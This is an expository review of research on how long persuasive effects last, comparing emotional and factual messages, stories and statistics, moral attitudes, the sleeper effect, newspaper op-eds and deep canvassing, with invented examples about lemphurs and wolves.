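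Other researchers in the 1930s did measure attitudes again after a delay. W. K. C. Chen published a paper on the retention of oral propaganda in 1936, and *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* covers six studies of whether the effects of films lasted. In one of these, children in Genoa, Illinois, saw *Four Sons*, a film sympathetic to Germans. The average attitude score of 87 of them fell from 5.66 before the film to 5.19 the day after, a shift in favour of Germans, and the researchers tested them again about six months later. This follow-up was much longer than the lemphur experiment's, but the study didn't compare the drama with a factual film, so it couldn't show whether the effects of feelings last longer than those of reasons.

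### Stable but open to attack

Stability doesn't guarantee resistance, and research on *matching effects* suggests that the kind of challenge matters. In this research, psychologists gave people a new attitude either through feelings or through information, and then tried to change it by one means or the other. Edwards found in 1990 that attitudes based on feeling changed more in response to emotional persuasion than to information, while attitudes based on information changed about equally in response to both. Fabrigar and Petty also found in 1999 that emotional persuasion worked better against attitudes with an affective basis than against those with a cognitive one. (These effects concern what an attitude rests on. They are separate from the finding that people respond more to the type of content they usually prefer.)

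A report that lemphurs damage fishing nets might barely affect a reader who loves them because of the diver's story, but a vivid account of one biting a child could turn him against them. His attitude would look very durable in a study that left out the biting story. Similarly, a wildlife agency that answers the shepherd's letter with more loss figures may change few minds among the people who now dread wolves. Letting them watch a wolf with her cubs might work better.

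Research on mixed feelings helps to explain why facts may fail in such cases. Someone who hears an opposing message often keeps the old reaction and adds a new one. In three studies with 7,700 expressions of attitude, Rocklage and Fazio found that when people had both positive and negative reactions to something, their overall attitude tended to follow the more emotional reaction. The man who loves lemphurs may accept that they damage nets and still favour them, because his affection is more emotional than his belief about the nets.

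However, research by Millar and Millar, also published in 1990, found the reverse of matching, with attitudes based on feeling more vulnerable to information. One suggested explanation is that Edwards's participants had little direct experience of the things they were judging, so a direct attack on their feelings may have overwhelmed them easily. People with more experience have more feelings to draw on, and may resist an emotional attack better than an unfamiliar argument. If so, results from invented products and animals could exaggerate how easily one emotional message can undo the effect of another.

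The matching experiments also provide little evidence about the timing that matters most for persistence. Campaigners want to know whether an attitude will survive an attack that comes months later, after the original feeling has weakened or the association has settled. To test this, researchers would have to delay the attack as well as the measurement, and include a group that never received the first message.

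### Attitudes that people see as moral

Seeing an attitude as a matter of right and wrong may also help it last. A moral basis differs from an affective one, since a person can calmly oppose factory farming on principle. But theories of moral attitudes tie them closely to emotion, which Luttrell and Togans give as one reason to expect these attitudes to be stable. Another is that people often treat their moral views as objective truths, and they don't expect their view of the facts to keep changing.

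In each of their five studies, people reported their attitudes and how far these reflected their moral beliefs, then reported the attitudes again later. Luttrell and Togans calculated how closely the second answer followed the first:

| Study | Topics | People followed up | Average delay | Slope, more moral | Slope, less moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alcohol | 454 | 58 days | 0.83 | 0.67 |
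| 2 | Five, including Barack Obama and coffee | 148 | 23 days | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Five, including gun control and gambling | 136 | 5 days | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Five, including Donald Trump and recycling | 85 | 18 days | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 5 | Affirmative action, marijuana, same-sex marriage | 572 | 30 days | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| All | 19 | 1,395 | | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A slope of 0.85 means that two people who were 10 points apart in the first survey would be 8.5 points apart in the second, on average. "More moral" and "less moral" attitudes are one standard deviation above and below the average for moral basis.

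The difference appeared in every study but was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in later attitudes. Luttrell and Togans suggest that this is partly because attitudes were fairly stable overall, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of answers. The effect also depended on the topic. It was clear for Donald Trump and same-sex marriage, but reversed for coffee and recycling. Whether people in general regard a topic as moral made no difference, so the effect seems to depend on whether the individual sees it as moral.

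People who think an issue is moral also tend to be sure about it, so certainty could explain why their attitudes last. Luttrell and Togans controlled for certainty and mixed feelings in all five studies, and for importance in four. The effect of moral basis remained significant in four studies and weakened to p = .09 in the first. Certainty separately predicted stability in those same four. Importance, which many psychologists treat as a mark of a strong attitude, predicted *less* stability in two studies, though in one of them this result disappeared when Luttrell and Togans tested importance alone.

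These slopes can't detect a change that moves everyone by the same amount, because people would keep their positions relative to each other. Like the study of gifts, these studies involved no persuasive message. Luttrell and Togans suspect that the effect of moral basis would be larger on unfamiliar topics, such as a newly proposed policy, where people form only a weak opinion unless they see something moral in it. The plan to bring back wolves would be a good test of this.

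They also suggest that moral attitudes may last partly because of who people spend time with. People who see an issue as moral are less tolerant of those who disagree, so they may surround themselves with people who share their view and avoid information that contradicts it. An attitude protected in this way could last for decades even if it couldn't withstand a good objection.

The evidence on resistance to persuasion is mixed. In one experiment, persuading people that their attitude had a moral basis made them harder to influence. But a later study found that moralised attitudes were more resistant to practical arguments but not to moral ones. This resembles the matching effect, in that the attitudes were most vulnerable to the kind of argument they were based on. Other research on several topics found no relation between moral basis and resistance.

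### Guilt, fear and the time of measurement

Researchers have spent decades studying campaigns that try to make people feel guilty or afraid, but much of this research measures what people think while they still feel the emotion, so it offers little evidence on delayed effects. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies with 7,512 participants that compared guilt appeals with neutral messages. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). This combines seven kinds of outcome, including guilt itself, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of attitude change alone.

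Most research on guilt appeals has measured their effects immediately, partly because emotional responses are often short-lived. That makes sense for measuring guilt itself, but to find out whether an attitude outlasts the guilt, researchers have to wait until the guilt has gone. The same is true of fear appeals. A smoker who has just seen a photograph of a diseased lung may sincerely intend to quit, but asking him that afternoon can't show what he will think next month.

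An immediate test could also underestimate an effect, because people sometimes put off deciding whether to do what a guilt appeal recommends, as Peng and colleagues note. In other cases people decide so quickly that the effect doesn't have to last. Guilt appeals often offer a way to relieve the feeling, such as giving to a charity, and someone who donates at once may feel that she has done her part. The charity keeps her money even if she never thinks about its cause again, so her donation is useful for measuring what the message achieved but doesn't reliably show whether her attitude changed for good.

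Peng and colleagues' meta-analysis tested, among other factors, whether effects differed between studies that measured them immediately and studies that waited. This comparison is a weak test of persistence because the two sets of studies may also differ in their topics, messages and audiences.

Measuring the same groups twice avoids that problem and can also reveal effects that grow. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes five longitudinal experiments, the first with 503 participants, on sentences that open with sensational words. Readers doubted these sentences more at first but came to believe them more over time. The researchers propose that people take sensational wording as a sign of unreliable journalism, then remember the claim but forget why they doubted it. If so, belief could grow even if readers' feelings about the topic did not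 last.

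## What memory keeps of stories, statistics and sources

A resident who reads the wildlife agency's report in March may not recall the loss figures when a pollster calls in April. She may then answer much as she would have without the report, even though nobody has given her a reason to change her mind and she might recognise every figure if she saw the page again. Psychologists call this a *retrieval failure*, meaning that the question does not bring back information that may still be in her memory.

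A person who forgets the figures behind a conclusion may still remember the conclusion, since, as Petty and Cacioppo point out, an attitude can outlast the information it was based on. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) draws on a theory with separate memory systems for events, such as hearing a message, and for meanings, such as favouring one side. The paper uses this theory to explain how people can remember a message that no longer influences them. Separate systems would also allow an opinion to last after all memory of the message is gone.

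People also forget why they doubted a claim, as readers of sensational headlines may do. Forgetting can therefore weaken a belief, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the person forgets.

### Reviews as figures and as stories

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how much of a belief remains after one day. They told participants about three hypothetical products, such as a restaurant, each with a set of positive and negative reviews. For each product, participants guessed the probability that a randomly drawn review would be positive. Participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible guess without further information was 50%.

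For one product, participants got a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a story, which gave the verdict of one randomly selected review and described the experience behind it in six or seven sentences. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale-looking fish and sushi that falls apart, waits a long time for a rude waiter, and leaves annoyed and determined never to return. For the third product, participants got no further information.

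Accurate guesses improved participants' chances of winning $30. The chance of winning, in per cent, was

**100 − (guess − truth)² / 100**

where the truth counts as 100 if the drawn review is positive and 0 if it is negative. Under this rule people do best by giving their honest opinion. Someone who thinks a positive review is 70% likely and says so has a 91% chance of winning if the review is positive and 51% if it is negative, which averages out at 79%. If she exaggerated and said 100, her average chance would be 70%. (To limit the cost, the researchers ran this lottery for only one participant in ten, chosen at random.)

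Participants made their guesses right after reading and again the next day. They knew from the start that the information would affect their pay in the second round, so they had a reason to remember it. The final sample was 985 people. Since everyone started from 50%, the distance from 50 can take the place of a comparison with a control group:

| | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retained share | Remembered type and direction |
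|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 68% | 61% |

At first, the statistics changed beliefs slightly more than the stories did. Within a day, the effect of the statistics fell by 73% and that of the stories by about a third. The stories then had more than twice the effect of the statistics, even though a single review is usually much weaker evidence than a summary of several.

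The researchers excluded people who had written the information down and those whose guesses had moved the wrong way after a statistic. The second exclusion makes the immediate effect of statistics look larger, and so exaggerates how much that effect declines. But the two rules together removed at most 50 people, too few to explain a gap of this size. About three in ten of those invited back are missing from the final sample, mostly because they didn't complete the second survey. This matters less than it would in most follow-ups, because each participant had read both a story and a statistic.

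### Why the figures were harder to retrieve

On the second day, participants also wrote down anything they remembered about each product. The last column of the table shows how many correctly recalled whether they had received a story or a statistic and whether it was favourable. 7% remembered the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details from the story. About 1.5% mentioned their guess from the day before, so few people seem to have answered by remembering it.

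The average retained share of 27% mostly reflects some people keeping nearly all of the change, rather than everyone keeping a little. Among participants who correctly remembered the type and direction of their information, stories and statistics kept almost the same share of their effect. The averages differed mostly because more people had forgotten the statistic altogether than the story.

Graeber and colleagues explain this through *interference*, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. A product's name serves as a cue, but it can bring back the wrong memory. Suppose someone has read that 4 of 13 reviews of a restaurant were positive and that 9 of 14 reviews of a bicycle were. These memories are so alike that a question about the restaurant may bring back the bicycle's figures or nothing useful. The story about Justin's sushi is harder to confuse with the bicycle reviews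 because it has little in common with them.

If this is right, beliefs should fade faster when memories are more alike and more slowly when they are more distinctive. Further experiments supported both predictions. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Stories lost more of their effect when they resembled each other, and both stories and statistics lost more when the products were similar. When the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic, its immediate effect stayed the same but more of it remained the next day, even though the imagined details were invented and added no evidence. Support was weak and mixed for another idea, that a story lasts because its parts fit together and relate closely to the product.

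This experiment may not apply as well to opinions people care about. Participants had no reason to form an attitude towards an imaginary restaurant, and a guess of 38% is not memorable. A farmer who reads about wolves, however, may decide that he is against them and remember that for years. The experiment also covered only one day and beliefs about a few similar products. It is good evidence that people can lose a belief when they fail to recall what it was based on, but weaker evidence about how often this happens with political or moral opinions.

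If retrieval is the problem, reminders should help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* applies this idea. In its first study, people read a message meant to protect them from a misleading petition about climate science, then saw the petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The researchers tested whether rereading the message on day 10 would slow the loss of protection.

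### Emotion or only detail

Justin's story has some emotion, since he leaves the restaurant annoyed, but much less than one about a shepherd finding her ewes torn open. The stories differed from the statistics mainly by including people, places and events. To test whether the one-sided tone mattered, the researchers gave some participants stories with mixed or neutral details.

People remembered the type and direction of the review for 61% of the one-sided stories, 55% of the mixed ones and 49% of the neutral ones, compared with 27% of the statistics. Neutral stories thus kept nearly two-thirds of the one-sided stories' advantage over statistics. Graeber and colleagues accept that emotion plausibly contributes, but their experiments on interference changed how distinctive the information was while keeping its emotional content fixed. Concrete detail therefore seems to explain most of the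 gap. How much emotion adds is unclear, because neutral and one-sided stories differ both in how clearly they support a conclusion and in how they make readers feel.

### Stories that survive a correction

A one-sided tone mattered much more when researchers openly took away the grounds for a belief. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) had 1,500 people judge four hypothetical companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's positive or negative recommendation, either alone or with a story pointing the same way. They guessed about the company's other evaluations without knowing whether the recommendation was about that company or another one, then guessed again after the researchers told them.

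Participants who learned that their recommendation was about another company should have returned to their starting point, since it was irrelevant. Those who had seen only the recommendation nearly did, with about 1 point of its effect left, but 4.2 points remained after a story. The difference persisted in further experiments that made the correction more prominent, and even in one that told people the information was irrelevant before they saw it. "False" here means that real information was attributed to the wrong company, not that it was invented.

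Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story leads people to imagine the company and recall others like it, which shifts their view before they weigh the recommendation. After the correction, they would be able to discount the recommendation but not undo the shift. Participants did report more vivid mental images after irrelevant stories. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice followed the direction of the story about twice as strongly as it followed a recommendation alone. Neutral stories had no more influence after the correction than recommendations did.

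This is closer to evidence about feeling than anything in the reviews experiment. But participants heard the correction and answered in the same session, so the experiment measures how well a belief withstands a correction, not how long it lasts. The remaining 4 points might have vanished by the next morning, or people might have forgotten the correction before the story and moved further towards the story.

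In the two experiments, distinctive details helped people remember a review even when the details were neutral, but only one-sided stories still had an effect after a correction. This suggests that different properties of a story matter for different outcomes, so an experimenter who finds that a story "lasted" would need to know which property was responsible before drawing any conclusion about emotion.

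### Narrative messages after weeks and months

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared the effects of narrative and non-narrative messages immediately after exposure and again 1 to 180 days later. Twelve of the studies were about health. Each study exposed participants to a message only once. The non-narrative messages gave reasons and evidence, as a brochure in a doctor's office does.

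Narratives had a small advantage of 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 later, which was not a significant change. The advantage was 0.17 and then 0.19 for attitudes, and 0.16 and then 0.13 for intentions. For beliefs, there was no significant advantage at either time. A brochure with explanations and examples is much easier to tell apart from other memories than "4 out of 13", which may explain why the reviews experiment found a large gap. The estimate for delayed beliefs also comes from only six studies, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.34, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

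It is tempting to read a lead at both times as a sign that narratives fade more slowly. But the lead only compares the two messages with each other, and it can stay the same whatever happens to each of them. In the following invented cases, it is always 0.14:

| | Narrative effect | Non-narrative effect | Retained share, narrative | Retained share, non-narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fades | 0.44, then 0.44 | 0.30, then 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
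| Both fade | 0.44, then 0.24 | 0.30, then 0.10 | 55% | 33% |
| Both grow | 0.44, then 0.54 | 0.30, then 0.40 | 123% | 133% |

If one message's lead over the other stays constant, the effects of both gained or lost the same number of points. Which message kept the larger share of its effect depends on whether the effects faded or grew, and only a comparison with a group that received no message can show that. Oschatz and Marker conclude that the effects of the two types fade together, but their figures are just as compatible with no fading. A lead could also shrink considerably and still exist at both times.

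There is some evidence that the lead shrinks over time. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, it fell by 0.002 for each additional day of delay (p = .037). They describe this as close to zero, but over 100 days it would add up to 0.2, more than the average lead. The trend comes from comparing studies that may differ in their topics and audiences, so it isn't strong evidence of fading, but it is a reason not to assume that the lead would last a year.

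They also tested whether *transportation*, the feeling of being absorbed in a story, explained why narratives were more persuasive. It explained a very small part of the narratives' immediate advantage and did not significantly explain the delayed one. These tests had little statistical power, so they can't rule out a role for absorption, but they don't support the idea that narratives stay persuasive because they absorb readers.

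### False facts in a kidnapping story

Some research suggests that a story's influence can grow over time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 58 people a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters make claims about the real world. Half of these claims were false, such as one that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. About half of the participants rated the claims immediately, and the rest rated them two weeks later.

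Compared with the control group, people who rated the claims immediately had moved 0.34 points towards the false ones on a 9-point scale, and those who rated them two weeks later had moved 0.61 points. The difference in ratings between true and false claims was also larger after two weeks, a significant interaction (p < .05). Appel and Richter suggest that readers discount what they read in fiction at first, then forget that it came from fiction.

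The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. The shift after two weeks was more than four times its standard error. The increase from 0.34 to 0.61 was 0.27, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.13, so the standard error of the increase is about 0.18. An increase that size could easily be due to chance. The significant interaction depends partly on the true claims, which people endorsed slightly more in the delayed group. With 29 story readers at each time, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

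Different people answered at each time, so no one's earlier answer could influence a later one, but differences between people add noise. The experiment included no factual text with the same claims, so it can't show that fiction has a more lasting effect than an essay. Its 81 participants are also too few to overturn the general expectation that persuasion fades.

### How a doubted message can gain influence

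Appel and Richter's proposed explanation is a version of the *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more persuasive after a delay because people's reason for doubting it no longer influences them. The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

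Pratkanis and colleagues draw the effect as two curves. One is the influence of the message, which starts high and falls slowly. The other is the influence of a *discounting cue*, anything that gives people a reason to reject the message, such as a warning that the source is unreliable. The cue pushes opinion the other way, and its influence disappears quickly. A person's opinion at any moment depends on the sum of the two, as in this invented example:

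| | Immediately | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the message | +12 | +6 |
| Influence of the cue | −12 | −2 |
| Observed effect | 0 | +4 |

The observed effect rises even though the influences of the message and the cue are both fading. It stays smaller than the effect of the message without the cue, so a campaign would gain nothing by making itself look unreliable.

An older explanation was that people forget who gave them the message. But in early experiments many still remembered the untrustworthy source, so psychologists proposed that the source and the message become *dissociated*, meaning that people remember both but no longer think of one when they think of the other. Pratkanis and colleagues prefer their two curves because dissociation doesn't explain why the order of message and cue mattered in their 17 experiments.

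In the last of these, students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week. Some then read a note from the editor saying that a new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Their opinions were at first close to those of a control group, but moved significantly towards the article's position over six weeks. This shift did not occur when the note came before the article. Students who saw no note were the most persuaded at first, but their agreement later fell. When students were telephoned six weeks later, only 8.4% could correctly recall what was in the editor's note.

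The sleeper effect was much harder to produce in the other 16 experiments, in which people read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions within the same session. Only 5 of 26 tests showed a significant effect, 4 of them when the warning came after the message. The average effect in those conditions was just 0.065 standard deviations. It was most reliable when participants picked out the important arguments, read the warning, and then rated how trustworthy the source was, which few people do when reading a newspaper.

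Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, reached similar conclusions from 72 data sets. People became more persuaded over time if both the arguments and the discounting cue, such as a warning about the source, had a strong impact at first. The increase was larger if the cue came after the message and if people had more ability or motivation to think about the message. This last condition fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which the effect of an argument is more likely to outlast the effect of the cue if people have thought about the argument. The sleeper effect therefore depends on specific conditions and doesn't show that poor arguments or strong feelings generally become more persuasive over time.

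Researchers can also mistake other changes for a sleeper effect. An audience may at first move away from a distrusted speaker's position, then return to its original view as that reaction wears off. Agreement may also rise in the control group, for instance because of the news. Some studies report a "relative" sleeper effect when a message from a distrusted source loses less influence than one from a trusted source, although nobody has become more persuaded. Researchers can conclude that a message has gained influence only if agreement rises above the control group's level and by more than any rise in that group.

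### The research behind the "Shocking!" headlines

The headline experiments that PsyPost described apply this idea to sensational wording. They come from *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters*, by Xiaoyu Zhou, Zhang Tan and three colleagues, published online in *Communication Research* in May 2025. In the first experiment, some people read a headline such as "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain", while others read it without "Shocking!" The rise in belief appeared 54 days later, when everyone rated the claims without the opening word. Later experiments found a similar rise after two weeks.

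The reported rise in belief is an initial loss wearing off, which doesn't show that sensational wording is persuasive in the long run. For that, belief would have to end up higher than among people who saw the plain headline. Repetition might also contribute to the rise, because people often find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains why theories disagree about how this effect changes over time. If it occurs because people forget where they saw a statement, it should grow, but if it occurs because the statement feels familiar, it should shrink.

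One of the experiments reminded some participants of the original headline, including its sensational opening, "Shocking!", but their belief still rose. If belief had risen because they had forgotten that word, the reminder should have brought back their doubt. The result fits better with the idea that people can remember a reason for doubt after it has stopped influencing them. The claims were all true statements about health and the participants were Chinese, so results might differ for false claims, political news or other audiences.

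The effect of warnings on false news could fade in the same way. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the possibility that readers later believe a story again because they no longer connect it with the label that disputed it. A test done on the day people see the label can't rule this out.

### When a story can stand in for an emotional message

Researchers often study emotion by comparing a story with a set of facts. The comparison helps someone choose between those two messages. If the shepherd's letter still has a larger effect than the agency's report after three months, a campaign against wolves should send the letter, whether it worked through horror, vivid detail or sympathy for the shepherd.

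As with the texts about the lemphur, though, the comparison can't show that emotion made the effect last unless the researchers also test a moving version of the story against a dull one. Few experiments on stories come close to this. Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis included studies whose messages had a plot and characters, whether or not they moved anyone. The false claims in the kidnapping story were passing remarks about matters such as exercise, so even a reader who feared for the victim had no particular feeling about those claims.

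Results from stories also don't automatically apply to other emotional messages. A photograph of a diseased lung can frighten a smoker without telling him a story, and "Shocking!" is meant to arouse readers but gives them no characters or events to remember. An analytic message can also have much of what makes a story memorable. If the agency's report described one typical farm alongside its loss figures, readers might find the figures easier to recall a month later, even if the description left them calm.

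## How long persuasion lasts on political issues people already know

People who read about the lemphur or Justin's sushi had no earlier opinion to go back to, and nobody argued with them about it afterwards. A resident who reads the wolf report may have had an opinion of wolves for years, and over the following weeks she will hear what her neighbours, her newspaper and perhaps a politician think. Her earlier opinion or the views she hears could make a change of mind about a real issue fade sooner than one about an invented object.

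### Going back to an old opinion

Lee (2005), in *Examining Attitude Decay in Previously Formed and Newly Formed Attitudes Following Persuasion*, compared familiar and unfamiliar topics. Students at Michigan State University read a short message in favour of higher tuition fees, against binge drinking, or in favour of apheresis donation, in which a machine removes one or two components of a donor's blood and returns the rest. They already disliked the idea of paying more tuition, but hardly any had heard of apheresis. They rated their topic from 1 to 7 before reading, right after reading and 23 days later:

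| Topic | Students | Before | Right after | 23 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tuition | 23 | 2.22 | 3.39 | 2.41 |
| Binge drinking | 19 | 3.87 | 3.56 | 4.24 |
| Apheresis donation | 21 | 4.05 | 6.01 | 5.82 |

Students kept 16% of their initial change on tuition and 90% on apheresis. The message about binge drinking made them view it slightly less favourably, but that change was gone three weeks later.

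The groups were very small, and the topics differed in more than familiarity. Students lose money if tuition goes up, while few people have reason to object to blood donors. The university was also running a campaign against heavy drinking at the time.

Other students in the experiment wrote an essay 21 days after reading their message, about a value it had appealed to, such as the importance of being successful. At the last measurement, two days later, those who had read about tuition favoured an increase more than they had right after reading (4.16, compared with 3.62). Lee concludes that the essay prevented decay, but their opinions could have slipped back during the three weeks before the essay moved them again.

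Lee takes one explanation for the difference between topics from a 1976 model by Hunter, Levine and Sayers, in which specific attitudes depend on broader ones. A student who opposes higher tuition may also think that education should be affordable. While she reads a message, she compares her opinion with it. Later she compares her opinion only with the broader belief, which pulls it back toward where it started. People have no broader beliefs tied to a procedure they have just heard of, so their opinions about it would not be pulled back in this way.

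The other explanation is that people hear other messages during the delay. Lee cites Kaplowitz and colleagues (1986), whose model predicts that the more weight these later messages carry, the closer a person's final attitude will be to their average position. A student's friends probably complain about tuition increases but don't talk about apheresis.

Later messages can have surprising effects, though. Suppose that a person's opinion is a weighted average of everything they have heard. Residents start at 40 on a 100-point scale of opposition to wolves, with a weight of 6. The agency's report argues for 80 and has a weight of 2, so its readers move to 50, an effect of 10 points. Then everyone, including the control group, hears four more messages with a weight of 1 each:

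| Later messages | Readers | Control group | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Four that argue for 20 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Four that argue for 80 | 60 | 56 | 4 |

The opposing messages return readers' opinions to exactly where they started, but most of the report's effect remains because the control group's opinions have shifted too. The effect shrinks more when the later messages agree with the report, since the control group then hears much the same argument. Lee had no control group, so the students' return to their old opinion doesn't prove that the message about tuition had stopped having an effect.

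### Newspaper opinion pieces

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each person one of five published opinion pieces or, as a control, none. All five pieces took libertarian positions, such as proposing a flat income tax or defending Wall Street. People spent two to four minutes reading, then answered policy questions immediately, 10 days later and 30 days later.

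The average immediate effect was 0.52 standard deviations, according to the paper's *Errata*. About half of it remained after 10 days, and it declined little further by day 30. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, using four of the pieces and a single follow-up after 10 days. The immediate effect on this group averaged only 0.28 standard deviations, and roughly half of it remained at the follow-up.

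Coppock and colleagues had expected the effect to go on falling between day 10 and day 30. They suggest that part of the effect came from the opinion piece temporarily bringing certain considerations to mind, and the rest from information that readers kept. This fits the curve, but so would other explanations. For example, half of the readers might have forgotten the piece completely while the other half kept their whole change of mind, much as people did with the statistics in the reviews experiment.

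Democrats moved less than Republicans at first (0.58 points on a 7-point scale, against 0.88), but the effect faded in a similar way in both parties. This counts against a strong version of the idea that old opinions pull people back. If they did, Democrats should have lost more of the effect, because a libertarian economic argument is further from what most Democrats believe. The evidence is weaker for issues such as abortion, because party is only a rough guide to what someone thinks about funding for Amtrak, the passenger railway, and many people may never have thought about Amtrak funding.

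The pieces mostly made arguments, but they were not purely analytic. One attacked the mismanagement of health care for veterans, which could easily make a reader angry. Coppock and colleagues used real, unaltered articles, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of an article changed people's minds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the three researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the five pieces. The researchers published their main analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out favourable results.

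### Science news and campaign advertisements

Articles about climate science made Americans' beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, but both effects faded in later surveys. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports the experiment, which randomly assigned what people read about climate change and surveyed them in four waves, the last of which had 2,898 respondents. Porter called the gains in understanding "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study*, a university news report.

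The climate articles and the opinion pieces both contained facts, so factual content can't be enough to make persuasion last. The difference may arise because people constantly hear about climate change from politicians, friends and the news, while few hear anything about Amtrak in a typical month. The opinion pieces' effects may also have lasted longer because opinion pieces tell readers what to conclude, and readers can remember that conclusion after forgetting the evidence.

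The effects of campaign advertisements can fade even faster. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), a candidate for governor let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomise when and how heavily his television advertisements ran in different media markets in 2006. Daily telephone polls showed that the advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect disappeared quickly. Coppock and colleagues cite this study to support the point that a large effect followed by steep decay suggests that a message brought something to mind without really changing it.

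*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) found longer-lasting differences. The researchers surveyed people 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after launching advertisements about climate change. Across the four surveys, the treated group was 2.25 times as likely as the control group to hold an accurate belief about how fast the climate is changing. In another test, the treated group was 3.5 times as likely to support investment in green energy. A third test found no significant effect, which the researchers blame on a badly worded question.

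These figures are averages over all four surveys, so they don't show how much of the initial effect was left at the end. The studies were also quasi-experiments, without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. Even so, a difference that lasted seven months would be unusual for a brief advertisement, and the test would be worth repeating with random assignment.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

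In *deep canvassing*, campaigners visit people at home, ask about their experiences, listen without judging and exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, where 56 canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. (*Science* had retracted an earlier article about canvassing on same-sex marriage by one of the organisations involved.)

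The conversations lasted about ten minutes. The canvasser told voters that they might have to decide whether to repeal a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and asked for their views. After showing a video with arguments on both sides, the canvasser asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different. The canvasser encouraged them to connect that experience to the lives of transgender people, then asked whether the conversation had changed their mind. The control group had a conversation about recycling.

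Across the two groups, 501 people came to the door. The researchers invited them to online surveys after 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months, without revealing any link to the canvassing, and 385 people answered the last one. The treated group was more accepting of transgender people in every survey, and felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a "feeling thermometer". The first survey took place three days after the conversation, so any effect that disappeared before then would not show up.

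Support for the law did not differ between the treated and control groups in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question from the third survey onwards. The treated group's support was then 0.36 points higher than the control group's on a 7-point scale, and 0.30 points higher at three months. Because this difference appeared only after the question changed, it isn't good evidence that the effect was delayed.

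Although deep canvassing relies heavily on personal stories, this experiment doesn't show that emotion made the effect last. The canvassers also presented arguments and repeatedly asked voters to reflect. Broockman and Kalla note that earlier research had linked such techniques to effortful thought, and effortful thought to durable attitude change, so the elaboration likelihood model could explain the result just as well. They say their experiment can't determine which part of the conversation mattered.

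In a later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) try to separate the effects of three strategies: recalling a similar experience of one's own, describing what a member of the other group has been through, and hearing about that person's experiences, which they call *perspective-getting*. Their field and survey experiments support perspective-getting. If that is right, the story voters heard may matter more than recalling their own experience, although such recall was central to the Miami conversations.

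Deep canvassing doesn't always have durable effects. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* describes a field experiment on reducing the number of people in jail, in which only half of the treatment conversations explicitly discussed racism against Black people. Both versions increased support for the policy after a week. But the effects persisted only to a limited extent, both when people saw an opposing message and at six months.

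### What the retained shares can and can't show

Few of these studies report enough data to calculate a retained share. The table below lists those that do, plus two of Lee's topics, whose figures are changes within a group rather than differences from a control group.

| Study | Topic | First measurement | Later measurement | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues, general public | Five policy issues | 0.52 SD, immediately | About 0.26 SD, 30 days | About 50% |
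| Coppock and colleagues, professionals | Four policy issues | 0.28 SD, immediately | About 0.14 SD, 10 days | About 50% |
| Lee, no essay | Higher tuition | 1.17 points, immediately | 0.19 points, 23 days | 16% |
| Lee, no essay | Apheresis donation | 1.96 points, immediately | 1.77 points, 23 days | 90% |
| Broockman and Kalla | Anti-discrimination law | 0.36 points, 6 weeks | 0.30 points, 3 months | 83% |

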